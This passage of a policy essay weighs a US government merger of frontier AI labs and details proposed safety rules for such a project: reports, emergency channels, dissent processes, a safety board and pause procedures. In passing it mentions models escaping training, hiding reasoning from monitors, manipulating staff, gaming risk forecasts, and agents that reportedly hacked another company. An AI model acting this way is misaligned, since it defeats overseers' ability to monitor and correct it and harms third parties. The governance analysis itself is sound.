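China might respond to a merger by speeding up, stealing more or even blockading Taiwan, as the previous section described. Opponents of a government project add that a merger would change what Chinese leaders think the technology is for. Companies that sell chatbots and coding assistants look like commercial competitors, but if Washington merges them under national-security officials and announces that it intends to win, Beijing has to plan for a weapon. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists peacefulness among the properties an AGI project should have, and its example of the opposite is a conflict started by a state that sees advanced AI as a threat to its security. A state has a reason to act before the project succeeds if it expects that success to make it permanently inferior.

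This seems the weakest of the four premises. American AI companies already work with the Pentagon, and a privately owned superintelligence would do little to reassure Beijing. A rival presumably fears most what the system can do, which doesn't depend on who owns it. Davidson and Hadshar also concede in the Forethought note that China may lack the computing power to speed up much. Two states that each run one project could negotiate limits and inspect each other's data centres, which would be harder to arrange among half a dozen companies. A government project may well frighten China, but there is little evidence about how much more it would do so than the present arrangement does.

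### The free-market case

Some of the loudest opposition to state control comes from people who don't share the safety argument's view of AI. Thierer's essay for the R Street Institute, published in June 2026, opposes both full government ownership and "soft" versions such as equity stakes. He sees markets as a process of discovery in which many companies try things and most fail, and he expects officials who part-own an industry to protect the companies they have already chosen. His best example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to set airline routes and fares. President Carter brought in the economist Alfred Kahn to fix it, but Kahn concluded that the airlines had captured the board so thoroughly that the government should abolish it, and he helped do so.

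Thierer also fears for free speech. The chairman of the Federal Communications Commission has threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war, and Thierer expects officials with power over AI companies to put similar pressure on what models may say. He notes that the Trump administration has already used its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant in Illinois open. This case is relevant to safety too, because officials with similar power over an AI company could presumably stop it from withdrawing a dangerous but popular model.

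David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, partly blames the big AI companies for the appeal of Senator Sanders's bill to put them under 50% public ownership (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). He said their chief executives had made the idea popular even among conservatives by playing up enormous risks without explaining the benefits, and that he could "almost support" the bill as a punishment for their stupidity. But he warned that nationalization would speed up a fusion of companies and government already under way, and that a "central government AI" could rewrite history, watch Americans and make benefits depend on approved behaviour.

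The charge that talk of catastrophe invites state control is partly right. Aschenbrenner predicts a government project because he expects AI to be so powerful and dangerous. Ackerman opens his call for nationalization with a hostile reading of Anthropic's safety proposals, in which regulators would block a model's release if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. He takes this as permission to kill up to 50. But the warnings that Sacks quotes were about mass unemployment, and Sanders mostly wants to share the profits and give the public a vote. Fortune (2026) reports that Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, also thinks momentum favours nationalization, but he complains about companies that blame AI for their layoffs. Even if talk of catastrophe invites state control, that is no reason for a laboratory to hide a danger it believes is real. A government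 that learned of the danger late would probably be more frightened and act more drastically.

The two camps can work together against a merger, and they overlap on surveillance and censorship. But they start from different premises, and would oppose each other on AI legislation if Washington gave up the idea of a merger. Thierer's argument holds even if AI never becomes much more capable, and he thinks licensing and mandatory review stifle innovation. A safety advocate may oppose a government project and still want the state to have the power to halt a training run, as Amodei does. Sacks calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture.

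### Lawful ways to resist

An opponent has five main lawful means, and they stop different things.

The most direct way to resist a government project is to limit emergency powers by statute. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he couldn't do so without authority from Congress. What Congress has authorised therefore matters a great deal. The Defense Production Act already allows the President to compel contracts. A new law could bar him from using it to merge laboratories or take over a training run, or could make any such order lapse after a few weeks unless Congress renews it. At present, Congress can vote to end a national emergency, but the President can veto the resolution. Trump could veto the new law too, so the Democratic majorities that arrive in January would need Republican votes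 to override him.

Competition policy works against private consolidation as well. Antitrust authorities can block a merger between laboratories, and government buyers can keep several suppliers in business. In the Forethought note, Davidson and Hadshar also suggest requiring the leading developer to sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. That would cap its lead, but it would also put powerful weights in more hands, which could make theft easier. Competition law is poor protection against the government, because the government enforces it. The Defense Production Act also gives companies a defence against antitrust suits when they cooperate under a government-approved agreement.

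Litigation is a stronger defense against government ownership of AI companies than against government direction of them. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, cite the legal scholar Ilya Somin's view that Sanders's plan would probably violate the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without fair payment. They add that Trump's existing equity deals lack clear government-wide statutory authority, and that people who design AI algorithms have free-speech rights in their designs. The International Center for Law & Economics likewise calls government ownership industrial policy "strapped to a First Amendment tripwire". But the Fifth Amendment only requires the government to pay for what it takes, which a frightened government would do, and neither the property argument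 nor the free-speech argument obviously stops an official from deciding when a training run ends.

Public campaigning can make a merger politically harder. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, argues that the United States "cannot out-nationalize a totalitarian state" and that bureaucracy would slow American innovators down. NetChoice has an evident interest in the outcome, and it assumes that going faster is good, so a safety group could hardly repeat its argument. Finally, staff can refuse to join. A merged laboratory needs the few hundred people who know how to train frontier models. An order under the Defense Production Act binds companies, but they can't compel an engineer to stay.

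### The price of losing

Resistance may fail, and the people who fought the project would then want a say in how it runs. An official choosing its advisers has little reason to pick people who called it a path to dictatorship.

Suppose, for illustration, that a government project has a 40% chance of happening, and that advocates who cooperate from the start could remove a fifth of the harm it would do. If opposing the project meant losing all of that influence, they should oppose it only if they could reduce its chance to below 32%. If they kept half of their influence after losing, a reduction to just under 36% would be enough. Either reduction would be hard for a few small organisations to achieve against a President who believes national security is at stake.

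The limited evidence suggests that organisations that resist suffer for it, but not necessarily permanently. After Anthropic refused to change its product for the Pentagon, the government labelled it a "supply-chain risk", although, as Huddleston and DeHaven point out, it could simply have cancelled the contract. Yet Anthropic was among the companies that signed the White House accord in September. This is less reassuring for an advocacy group, which has no frontier model that the government might want.

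The example also assumes that cooperation would remove a fifth of the harm. Anyone convinced by the power-concentration argument will think that far too optimistic, because a powerful project could, by its fifth year, ignore the safeguards that advocates won in its first. If cooperation removed only a twentieth, resistance would be worthwhile if it cut the chance from 40% to below 38%. Someone who wants to keep both options open might start with the limits on emergency powers. She can argue for those in Congress without telling the Pentagon that its project should never exist, and the limits will still apply if the project goes ahead.

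## The argument for shaping whatever happens

Davidson and Hadshar lean against merging the American laboratories, but they are too unsure to recommend fighting a merger. In the Forethought note, they recommend making a good outcome more likely whether there is one project or several, and mostly not trying to influence which of the two happens.

People who favor shaping whatever happens argue that the good and bad versions of each arrangement seem to differ more than the arrangements do from each other. A single project could be a monopoly that gives unchecked power to a few people with great influence in Washington. It could also be a limited body that only does pre-training and safety testing, and must share models almost as good as its best with companies that adapt them and sell access. Several private developers could work under badly aimed rules that waste safety researchers' time and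 prevent nothing, or under rules that reliably stop dangerous work. People who disagree about whether to merge developers into a single project can often agree on which version of each arrangement they would prefer.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers show when this advice is right. Suppose that, on a scale of how well things turn out, private development scores 50, a well-designed government project scores 70, and a badly designed one scores 20. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance of a takeover that ends in a government project, and a 40% chance that such a project would be well designed. A project then scores 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 20 = 40 on average. Advocates can try to change either probability.

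| What advocates achieve | Calculation | Overall value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 40 | 47 | |
| They cut the chance of a takeover from 30% to 28% | 0.72 × 50 + 0.28 × 40 | 47.2 | 0.2 |
| They raise the chance of good design from 40% to 50%, so that a project averages 45 | 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 45 | 48.5 | 1.5 |

Shaping is much more valuable in this example, but mostly because the example assumes that advocates can improve the design by ten points and reduce the chance of a takeover by only two. Each point of improvement in the design is worth 0.15, and each point off the chance of a takeover is worth 0.1. If the same effort could cut the chance of a takeover by 15 points, the two strategies would be equally valuable.

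The design may be easier to influence than the takeover itself. Whether the government takes over may depend on what a President fears and what China does, whereas the design may depend on a few dozen pages that someone has to draft in a hurry. But nobody has measured how hard either is to change, and a law limiting emergency powers might well lower the chance of a takeover by more than two percentage points. The starting probabilities matter too. If the chance of a takeover were below 20%, or the chance of good design below 30%, lowering the first by a point would be worth more than raising the second by a point.

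At a 60% chance of good design, a project averages 50, the same as private development, so changing the probability of a takeover gains nothing. Above 60%, resisting a takeover makes the expected outcome worse. If the chance were 70%, a project would average 55, and each percentage point cut from the probability of a takeover would lower the expected outcome slightly.

The example also assumes that the value of private development stays at 50 however competent the government is. Davidson and Hadshar point out that good versions of both arrangements probably go together, because running one project well and regulating several well both require a competent government. If that competence also raised the value of private development to 60, a single project would need an 80% chance of good design to match it.

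Finally, 20 may be far too high a score for a bad project. Someone who expects it to end in permanent dictatorship might score it at −100. The ten-point improvement in design then gains 5.1 and the two-point cut in the chance of a takeover gains about 1.6, so shaping still gains more overall. But each point of resisting is now worth more than each point of shaping (0.82 against 0.51). People who worry most about power concentration should therefore shape a project only if they think its design is a good deal easier to change than its likelihood.

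### Measures that help either way

A measure that improves every outcome avoids most of this guesswork. If it added just two points to private development and to both kinds of project, the gain would be two points whatever the chance of a takeover. Davidson and Hadshar suggest two such measures: reliable ways to stop anyone from giving an AI system a secret loyalty, and research into better security.

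Winter and Bullock (2026), of the Institute for Law & AI, propose a longer list of measures in *Radical Optionality*. They argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now while building the capacity to regulate well if they have to. The table combines their main measures with those of Davidson and Hadshar.

| Measure | If companies stay in charge | If the government starts a project |
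|---|---|---|
| Checks for secret loyalties | The army can trust the systems it buys | The project's leaders can't easily plant a loyalty to themselves |
| Security for weights and methods | A developer can delay a release without a thief making the delay pointless | The project doesn't start with a model that a rival has already copied |
| Regular reports to a federal agency | Officials hear of a danger before a release | Officials already know what each laboratory has built |
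| Protection for whistleblowers | Staff can report a danger even if nobody has broken a law | Staff can report to someone outside the project, if the law covers classified work |
| Government testing of models | Companies don't mark their own work | An agency outside the project has the skill to check it |
| Hiring of AI experts | People who understand the models write the rules | The project doesn't depend entirely on the companies it replaced |

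Winter and Bullock start from four assumptions. AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did may arrive within ten years. Nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it. A technology with large military uses will need some government oversight. And building a competent agency takes years, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will have to act without the people or information it needs.

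Winter and Bullock's proposal is radical mainly in how much it would spend. They want governments to commit almost unlimited money and political effort, because they think the stakes justify even a policy with a 95% chance of achieving nothing. They want Congress to give CAISI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models for the Commerce Department) a firm legal basis, a wider mandate and more money. Britain's equivalent gets roughly ten times as much funding. They also suggest a reserve corps of private-sector experts the government could call on in an emergency.

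The burden on companies would be light by comparison. The Biden administration proposed a rule that would have required about five companies to send the government one email every few months. The government abandoned the proposal after Trump revoked the executive order it was based on.

Winter and Bullock think their programme would help whichever way AI development goes. If Aschenbrenner's project goes ahead, officials with good information and qualified staff will run it better. The programme would also serve the goal of the cryptocurrency pioneer Vitalik Buterin, who wants to avoid closed, centralised development, because a government with other options is less likely to seize control in a panic.

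The plan depends on agencies that can attract and keep experts. One reader of a shorter version by Bullock (2026) objected that a Supreme Court ruling in June had just ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission, whose members the President can now fire at will. The reader thought this would make it very hard to build an expert staff there. The commission's head is now a vice chair of Trump's Super Intelligence Force, so the objection concerns the people who are writing federal policy.

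Timing is also a problem. Winter and Bullock published their essay in April 2026, and in November Amodei asked Congress for measures that go well beyond preparation. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may one day stop being enough, and that people may disagree about when that day has come. An advocate who thinks it came this autumn will find the programme useful but too slow.

### Whether planning brings a takeover closer

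Winter and Bullock consider the objection that a government that has built the capacity to intervene will find reasons to use it. They reply that reports, tests and new staff are less open to abuse than emergency powers, and they deliberately left out any expansion of the Defense Production Act. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows why they hesitated to include one. They think the government was abusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime in that dispute, but they can also imagine an emergency in which a President would need to do the same things quickly.

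The distinction is useful, but information also gives a government power. A government that knows which laboratory is ahead, how it protects its weights and which researchers matter most could take over that laboratory much faster.

A detailed plan for a government project might also help to bring one about. Some readers suspected that Aschenbrenner meant his essay to do this, since he called the project inevitable and made joining it sound glamorous. The history of the atomic bomb gives the worry some weight, because Leo Szilard had far more influence over whether the American programme began than over what it did. In 1939 he drafted the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that warned President Roosevelt about such bombs and helped start the programme. In 1945 he organised a petition against using the bomb on Japan without warning, but it had no effect.

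In the worked example, a plan can make a takeover much more likely and still be worth writing. If it raises the chance of good design from 40% to 50%, the chance of a takeover would have to double from 30% to 60% to cancel the gain (0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 45 = 47). But if the plan raises the chance of good design only to 42%, a rise of three or four percentage points in the chance of a takeover is enough to cancel it. The objection is therefore much stronger against a plan that officials would praise but ignore than against one they would follow.

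Officials might well praise safety advice and ignore it. A President could announce a project with a safety board, cite the experts who recommended one, and never give the board any authority. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether such a project is likely or desirable and covers only how to reduce the harm if it happens. This is shaping without endorsing, but a White House press release would probably leave out the disclaimer. Advocates can reduce this risk by putting safeguards into general laws on testing or whistleblowing, which don't require anyone to propose a project.

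Shaping can also become an excuse, because a safety researcher who tells herself that someone worse would take her place can justify helping with almost anything. The example offers a rough test for the period before a takeover. She should resist if she thinks the chance of good design has fallen below 30% and design is no easier to change than the odds of a takeover. The test no longer helps once the project exists, because there is no takeover left to prevent. If she can't describe a version of the project she would refuse to work on, she is probably going along with it rather than shaping it.

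Outsiders may also have no influence at all. So far they have had some influence over public legislation. California and New York have passed laws that make frontier developers publish their safety policies, and in 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Federal law has been harder to influence. Winter and Bullock report that a bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal for federal testing of models never had a serious chance of passing. A classified project would give outsiders even fewer chances to influence decisions. If they could raise the chance of good design by only one point, they would gain 0.15, less than the 0.2 from cutting the chance of a takeover by two points. This is a good reason to do the shaping early, while the debate is still public.

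### Building the means to stop

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, reject the choice between private companies and a government project because they think both are likely to end in catastrophe. Their report gives the view of the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, rather than the whole institute's. They expect AI systems far more capable than people to cause human extinction by default, since nobody knows how to inspect such a system's goals or shape them reliably.

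*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* favours a global halt on frontier AI, which might last for decades. It acknowledges that the political will for a halt doesn't exist yet, so it first calls for an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI work worldwide if governments decide to. It compares this approach with a US national project, light regulation much like today's, and a standoff in which countries slow each other down by threatening sabotage. Its risk ratings for these scenarios are based on judgement rather than measurement.

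| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting authoritarian rule or other bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

By these ratings, replacing today's companies with a national project would make misuse less likely but war and lock-in more likely, and the risk of losing control would stay high. Barnett and Scher call the project "extremely dangerous" and list seven ways it could fail, any one of which would stop it from reaching its goals. For example, China could overtake it, its AI could be misaligned, or it could build superintelligence and still be unable to prevent nuclear retaliation. Even if the project had an 80% chance of avoiding each failure, and the seven were independent,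 it would have only about a 21% chance of avoiding them all.

Someone who accepts this view would put different values into the worked example. Suppose private development is worth 10, a well-designed project 15, a badly designed one 5 and a halt 80. Raising the chance of good design by ten percentage points now gains only 0.3, while raising the chance of a halt by two percentage points gains about 1.4. The disagreement with Davidson and Hadshar is therefore mostly about the risk from misaligned AI. They estimate that the risk is low, so a project's design can make a large difference to the outcome. Barnett and Scher think the risk is so high that almost any project would end badly.

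Winter and Bullock object that an international ban on frontier development has no realistic chance of becoming law soon, and that authoritarian states would almost certainly continue the research. This is a stronger objection to the halt than to the Off Switch, because a government that doesn't intend to stop may still want to know where advanced chips are and what other countries are doing with them. But the Off Switch is also dangerous, since whoever controls the world's computing power could abuse that control. Barnett and Scher acknowledge this, and rate the risk of bad lock-in as medium even in the scenario they prefer.

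Barnett and Scher don't endorse a national project, but they discuss how to make one marginally safer. They suggest improving safety teams, model evaluations and similar institutions now, so that a project would inherit better ones. Some of the work, such as protecting model weights and finding out what rival countries can build, would also help with a halt. If a project's leaders came to think its strategy was too dangerous, they could turn to designing the technology for enforcing a halt.

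Hastings-Woodhouse likewise wants the project's leaders to keep the option of giving up the race, set up emergency pause procedures and prepare for talks with rival states. An advocate who shares the MIRI team's fears could help shape a project on those terms, but she would care more about whether it could stop than about who owned it or sold its products. Barnett and Scher say that one of the most important unanswered questions is how a national project would realise that its strategy was too dangerous.

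## Safety rules inside a single government project

Hastings-Woodhouse makes the most detailed attempt to answer Barnett and Scher's question. She interviewed experts in AI safety and governance, then designed seven safety features for a US government project. Much of the design addresses the problem that the first person to notice a model has become dangerous will probably be a fairly junior engineer, several levels below the people with the authority to stop the project. She borrows most of her solutions from nuclear regulators, intelligence agencies and factories.

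### Reports and emergency messages

Technical staff would have to report to the project's leaders at regular intervals (such as every quarter), whenever "effective compute" had grown by a set factor, and whenever a model showed a capability on a prepared list. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as extra chips, so a training method that doubled what the same chips could do would also trigger a report. When Hastings-Woodhouse wrote, OpenAI's rules required new tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. Over a 64-fold increase, that means six rounds of tests at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and two at DeepMind.

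The list of capabilities is the hardest part to write. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report very large training runs and the results of their safety tests to the government, but it did not specify which tests to run or which capabilities to report. The project's list would specify both, and staff would have to report a capability well before it became dangerous enough to require a stop to training. For example, if the project must stop once a model can guide an amateur through building a biological weapon, staff might report a model that can help with two or three of the steps.

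A list covers only dangers someone has thought of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. Staff discovered the failures while using the model internally, and OpenAI suspended their access. The calendar and compute triggers would at least require someone to examine such a model, though they wouldn't specify what to look for.

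For sudden dangers, Hastings-Woodhouse wants an emergency channel modelled on CRITIC, the Critical Information Communications system that US agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the President and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour. Under the 1979 rules, any government official could write a message, but only the National Security Agency could send it on, and an automated system delivered it to every recipient at once, ahead of less urgent traffic. The State Department still runs drills that aim for delivery in under ten minutes. The AGI version would also have to accept messages from contractors, since many of the project's engineers would be contractors.

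A fast message is less useful if the recipient doesn't understand it. A President knows roughly what a missile launch means, but may not know what to do when told that a model has begun to hide its reasoning from its monitors. The drills would therefore need to include the people who decide as well as those who pass on the message.

### Dissent and whistleblowing

Most safety concerns are not emergencies. A researcher may think, for example, that a test is too easy, or that her team has taught a model to conceal a fault instead of removing it. Some government agencies have dissent channels for such cases, but leaders often have little obligation to respond. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Differing Professional Opinions process, which is supposed to settle the disagreement. Three people, ideally experts in the subject from outside the employee's chain of command,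 review the case, and the employee can appeal their decision. The AGI project could draw the panel from its internal auditors, and a surrogate could argue the researcher's case to keep her anonymous.

The surrogate may not hide the dissenter's identity for long. If only six people understand how a model's reward system works, a detailed objection to it will greatly narrow the search. Retaliation sometimes happens even at agencies that forbid it, and fear of it deters people from using the existing channels. The commission's staff also work for a regulator that looks for faults in other people's reactors, whereas a dissenter in the AGI project would be delaying her own colleagues.

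A researcher who reports a safety concern would need legal protection, and current law gives her less than it seems to. Since 2013, federal law has protected contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Suppose she believes there is a 5% chance that the next model will deceive its overseers and cause a catastrophe, but can't say when or how. The danger is surely substantial, but she would struggle to prove that it is specific, and other experts might testify that there is no danger. It is also unclear whether the law protects someone who raises a concern through a dissent channel. The US Office of Special Counsel, which handles whistleblowers' complaints, calls that question "untested".

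Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that Congress protect anyone with a "reasonable belief" that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely, and write dissent channels for employees and contractors into the statutes. This would help the researcher with the 5% estimate, because she would no longer have to prove the danger. A court would still have to decide which beliefs are reasonable in a field where experts' estimates differ enormously. Congress would also have to specify who may hear a classified disclosure. An inspector general is an obvious choice, but the researcher may also need a route to Congress if the inspector general works for an administration that wants the project to hurry.

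### Thresholds and checkpoints

The project would also set limits in advance on how dangerous a model may become before work on it stops. With no American competitor, it should find it easier than a company does to keep to those limits. It would need "limit evals" to know when a model had reached one. These are expensive tests of whether a model can complete a whole catastrophic task, not just answer questions about part of it. If nobody can develop good enough tests in time, Hastings-Woodhouse thinks that alone should trigger a pause.

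Even a model that crosses no threshold would need approval at four checkpoints. At each one, the technical team would have to present a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The table gives examples of questions that such an argument might have to answer.

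| Checkpoint | What the team wants to do | A question for the safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Before pre-training | Start the long first stage of training | Could the model escape or copy itself before training ends? |
| After pre-training | Adapt the model and add safety features | Might this teach it to hide bad behaviour? |
| Before internal deployment | Let staff use it, for instance to speed up research | Could it mislead the people who use it? |
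| Before each expansion of its permissions | Give it more data, computing power or access to other systems | What could it do with this particular access? |

The burden of proof falls on the people who want to go ahead. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly requires reactor designers to show that a large core meltdown is expected less than once in 10,000 years. The project's board would set similar limits for AI, perhaps stricter for an irreversible loss of control than for other dangers.

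The checkpoints also start much earlier than the risk processes that AI companies have adopted to comply with the law, because the government project would need permission before training began. The main risk process in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses Californian and European rules, applies to models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to internal models that might get around human oversight.

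### The board

A civilian board of technical experts would hear the safety cases. Congress would give it the legal power to approve or refuse training at a new scale, as well as each planned use of a model in the project's own research. Easily reversed decisions, such as changing the reporting rules, would need a simple majority, while deploying a new model internally or resuming training after a pause would need a supermajority. The board would judge only technical safety, not strategy, so it could keep a training run stopped but couldn't decide what to offer China in return for a joint pause. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that the line isn't always clear, since fear of a rival may affect how much risk board members accept.

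Her model for appointments is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the government's own nuclear weapons sites. The President nominates up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. The law requires them to be respected experts in nuclear safety, and the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of suitable candidates.

The Energy Department has to answer this board's recommendations but doesn't have to accept them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has binding powers but uses them mostly on commercial power plants. Congress therefore settled for advisory oversight of safety at the weapons sites, and Hastings-Woodhouse is asking it to go further than that with a technology that may matter even more to national security. She has good reasons, but her precedents suggest that Congress would find it difficult to agree.

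Deciding who is qualified is also hard. Machine-learning researchers generally expect less danger, and expect it later, than people who work on AI safety. In a survey of 111 AI experts, most had not heard of some basic concepts in the debate about catastrophic risk, and familiarity with those concepts strongly predicted how much risk they saw. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore choose members for their knowledge of loss of control and extreme misuse, not for their general publication record. She suggests looking for them at CAISI (the government's testing centre), at independent organisations such as METR and Redwood Research, and among people who test weapons systems for the Pentagon.

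A sceptic could reply that this selects for people who are already worried. Familiarity with the subject may cause concern, but worried people are also more likely to read about it. Excluding everyone who doubts the danger would make the board look rigged. A President in a hurry could just as easily find five well-qualified people who think the danger is exaggerated. The limit of three members per party doesn't help much, because opinions about AI risk don't follow party lines closely.

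The supermajority rule gives some protection, because on a board of five where a restart needs four votes, two worried members can keep a run stopped. But if the President fills four seats with people who expect no catastrophe, those four can restart it on their own. Congress could require that several members have tried to make a frontier model misbehave, since people can have that experience whatever they believe about the risk.

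### One pause from start to finish

If a junior engineer sees that a model in training has started looking for ways out of its closed environment, she can halt the run without asking her manager. She calls the project's point of contact, a senior colleague on a rota, who is the only other person needed to carry out the halt. While on duty, he is not allowed to interact with the model, in case it has learned to manipulate people. The data centre has no connection to outside networks, so it has no remote off switch. The President would also have to go through the point of contact to stop the run.

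Within an hour of the halt, the engineer sends a report justifying it to the internal auditors and the risk-monitoring team. Someone more senior has to approve any pause longer than an hour. If the threat seems credible, the matter goes to the board and a senior official in the executive branch within a few more hours. If nobody can settle it at a lower level, the board decides. The technical team then presents a safety case for restarting, which needs a supermajority of the five board members. If that means four votes and only three members find the case convincing, the run stays stopped.

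This procedure has a weak point in its first few hours. Once the case reaches the board, the run stays stopped unless a supermajority agrees to restart it. Before then, longer pauses need more senior approval, and staff can settle the matter without the board. A manager who is already behind schedule could decide that the engineer had misread a log file and restart the run. The engineer could still use the dissent process, but the run would resume long before a panel met. It would be safer to let a manager extend a pause but not end it, or to require the risk-monitoring team's agreement before anyone restarts the run.

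OpenAI has a rule with a safer default, which is to pause when in doubt. It tightened its monitoring after its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes. Software inspects what the most capable models do in training and tests that involve tools, and automated investigators follow up on anything suspicious. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The pause therefore doesn't depend on senior staff being available.

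Other industries have long let junior staff stop work. Any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord that halts it. Airlines train junior crew members to challenge their captains, which they began doing after several fatal crashes in the 1970s. Many construction and manufacturing companies have "stop work authority" programmes, and in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980) the Supreme Court upheld the right of workers to refuse a task that they reasonably fear could kill or seriously injure them. But that right covers only a worker's own tasks, so the project would need its own rule to let a worker stop everyone else's work.

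A foreign agent could use the same rule to slow the project down. Hastings-Woodhouse replies that the damage is limited because any stop longer than an hour needs senior approval. A rough calculation supports her. If 1,000 people could stop the main training run and each wrongly did so for an hour once a year, the project would lose 1,000 of the year's 8,760 hours, or about six weeks. That delay would matter in a close race, but the estimate is probably too high, and a spy who kept raising false alarms would soon attract attention. He could do more harm with a single well-prepared false alarm. The one-hour limit wouldn't help if he planted evidence that took auditors three weeks to disprove.

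She also considers letting staff only request a pause, which another team would have to review quickly. She thinks this may be too slow, because nobody can rule out that an AI system will improve itself far beyond human ability within hours or even minutes. But if the danger develops within minutes, an engineer who has to write down what they saw and find a colleague will also be too late. Authority to pause a run immediately helps most with dangers that take an hour or two to develop. For faster ones, the project would need an automatic pause. OpenAI has proposed this in its own guidelines, under which a serious alert would pause the run and call the person on duty.

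### Auditors and risk estimates

Two separate teams would watch the project from inside. Internal auditors would check that staff follow the safety rules and look for ways the safety methods could fail. Risk monitors would estimate, at each checkpoint, the probability of each kind of disaster if the work continued. Hastings-Woodhouse separates them because managing risk involves value judgements about which dangers are worth accepting, whereas estimating it should only describe how large they are. Otherwise, a team that had promised the President a new model by June might underestimate the risk in order to meet the deadline.

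A 1983 National Research Council report, mostly about hazardous chemicals, made the same distinction. It did not recommend separate staff, because the two groups might then stop talking to each other. She accepts that risk, given the stakes, and proposes weekly meetings to reduce it.

Inspectors general, who audit government agencies, can already demand records, issue subpoenas and receive disclosures from whistleblowers. The Pentagon's inspector general reports to Congress twice a year, and those reports become public within 60 days, except for parts that would endanger national security. But an ordinary inspector general's office is unlikely to know how a model might fake good behaviour in a test. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore suggests a special inspector general with technical staff, like those Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan and the 2008 bank bailout.

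The risk monitors' job is harder, because there is no established way to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. She expects their estimates for the next stage of training to be better than long-range forecasts, which seems right. She also suggests that the team might use the project's own AI models as forecasters, if the board approves. That would be a bad idea for the most important question, how likely the models are to be misaligned, because a misaligned model has an obvious reason to give a low number.

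### How much research to hand to AI

An AGI project would probably use its own models to speed up its research, and Hastings-Woodhouse wants the board to set limits on this beforehand. The safety teams would write a plan saying how much authority an AI system may have and which safety problems automated researchers should work on. The project would also set a hard limit on how much AI may speed up its work. If AI makes research 30 times faster, people may need to spend 30 times as many hours reviewing it, and she doubts they could keep up.

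She doesn't propose a number for the limit, and it would be hard to measure because nobody can say precisely whether a project is moving three or five times as fast as it would have without AI. The board could more easily limit how many AI researchers run at once, or how many experiments they may start without a person's approval.

Companies already use AI for some of the reviewing. OpenAI's monitoring relies on automated investigators, and Help Net Security reports that the company expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. This reduces the hours people spend on review, but the safety case then has to cover the monitors as well as the model being monitored.

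### A President who fears losing the race

Suppose the board votes to keep the run stopped while intelligence suggests that China is two months from building AGI, and the President wants to restart it. The design lets him halt a run on his own but not resume one, so overriding the board would break the law.

The President may not have to override the board. After June's Supreme Court ruling on the Federal Trade Commission, the members of a safety board might have no protection against dismissal either, so he could fire the two who voted against him. If the law requires approval from four-fifths of the serving members, the remaining three could restart the run immediately. If it requires four votes regardless of vacancies, the board couldn't approve anything until the Senate confirmed at least one replacement. Congress could specify the second rule with one sentence in the statute. The statute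 should also require the project to tell Congress about every dismissal and every order to proceed without approval.

Hastings-Woodhouse tries to make such a confrontation less likely by giving the President more accurate information about rivals. A geopolitics division, separate from the people building the AI, would track foreign progress. The builders would have a reason to exaggerate that progress, because a close race justifies more money and fewer delays. She thinks Western observers have often overestimated Chinese AI. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, American technology shares fell sharply, although later analysis suggested that R1 was about as good as existing trends implied.

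The division would also prepare detailed plans for five crises: a pause in the American project, a threat of war, a Chinese AGI, the theft of model weights and an attempt by insiders to seize power. If the American project paused, the United States would tell China, show it evidence of the danger if it could, and try to negotiate a treaty.

Better intelligence helps if the race is imaginary, but if China really is two months away, accurate reports will make the President more impatient. In that case, the treaty is the design's only alternative to restarting, and it works only if each side can check that the other has stopped. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but inspectors in a data centre would find no physical trace that distinguishes a forbidden training run from a permitted one.

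Hastings-Woodhouse wants a separate verification project at one of the Energy Department's national laboratories, perhaps Sandia. It could operate outside the AGI project's strictest security and collaborate with other countries, since rivals also benefit from reliable inspection. Its engineers would study chips that need a licence to keep running, or that can't connect into clusters large enough to train a frontier model. The government could use the Defense Production Act to make the chipmaker Nvidia prioritise the work.

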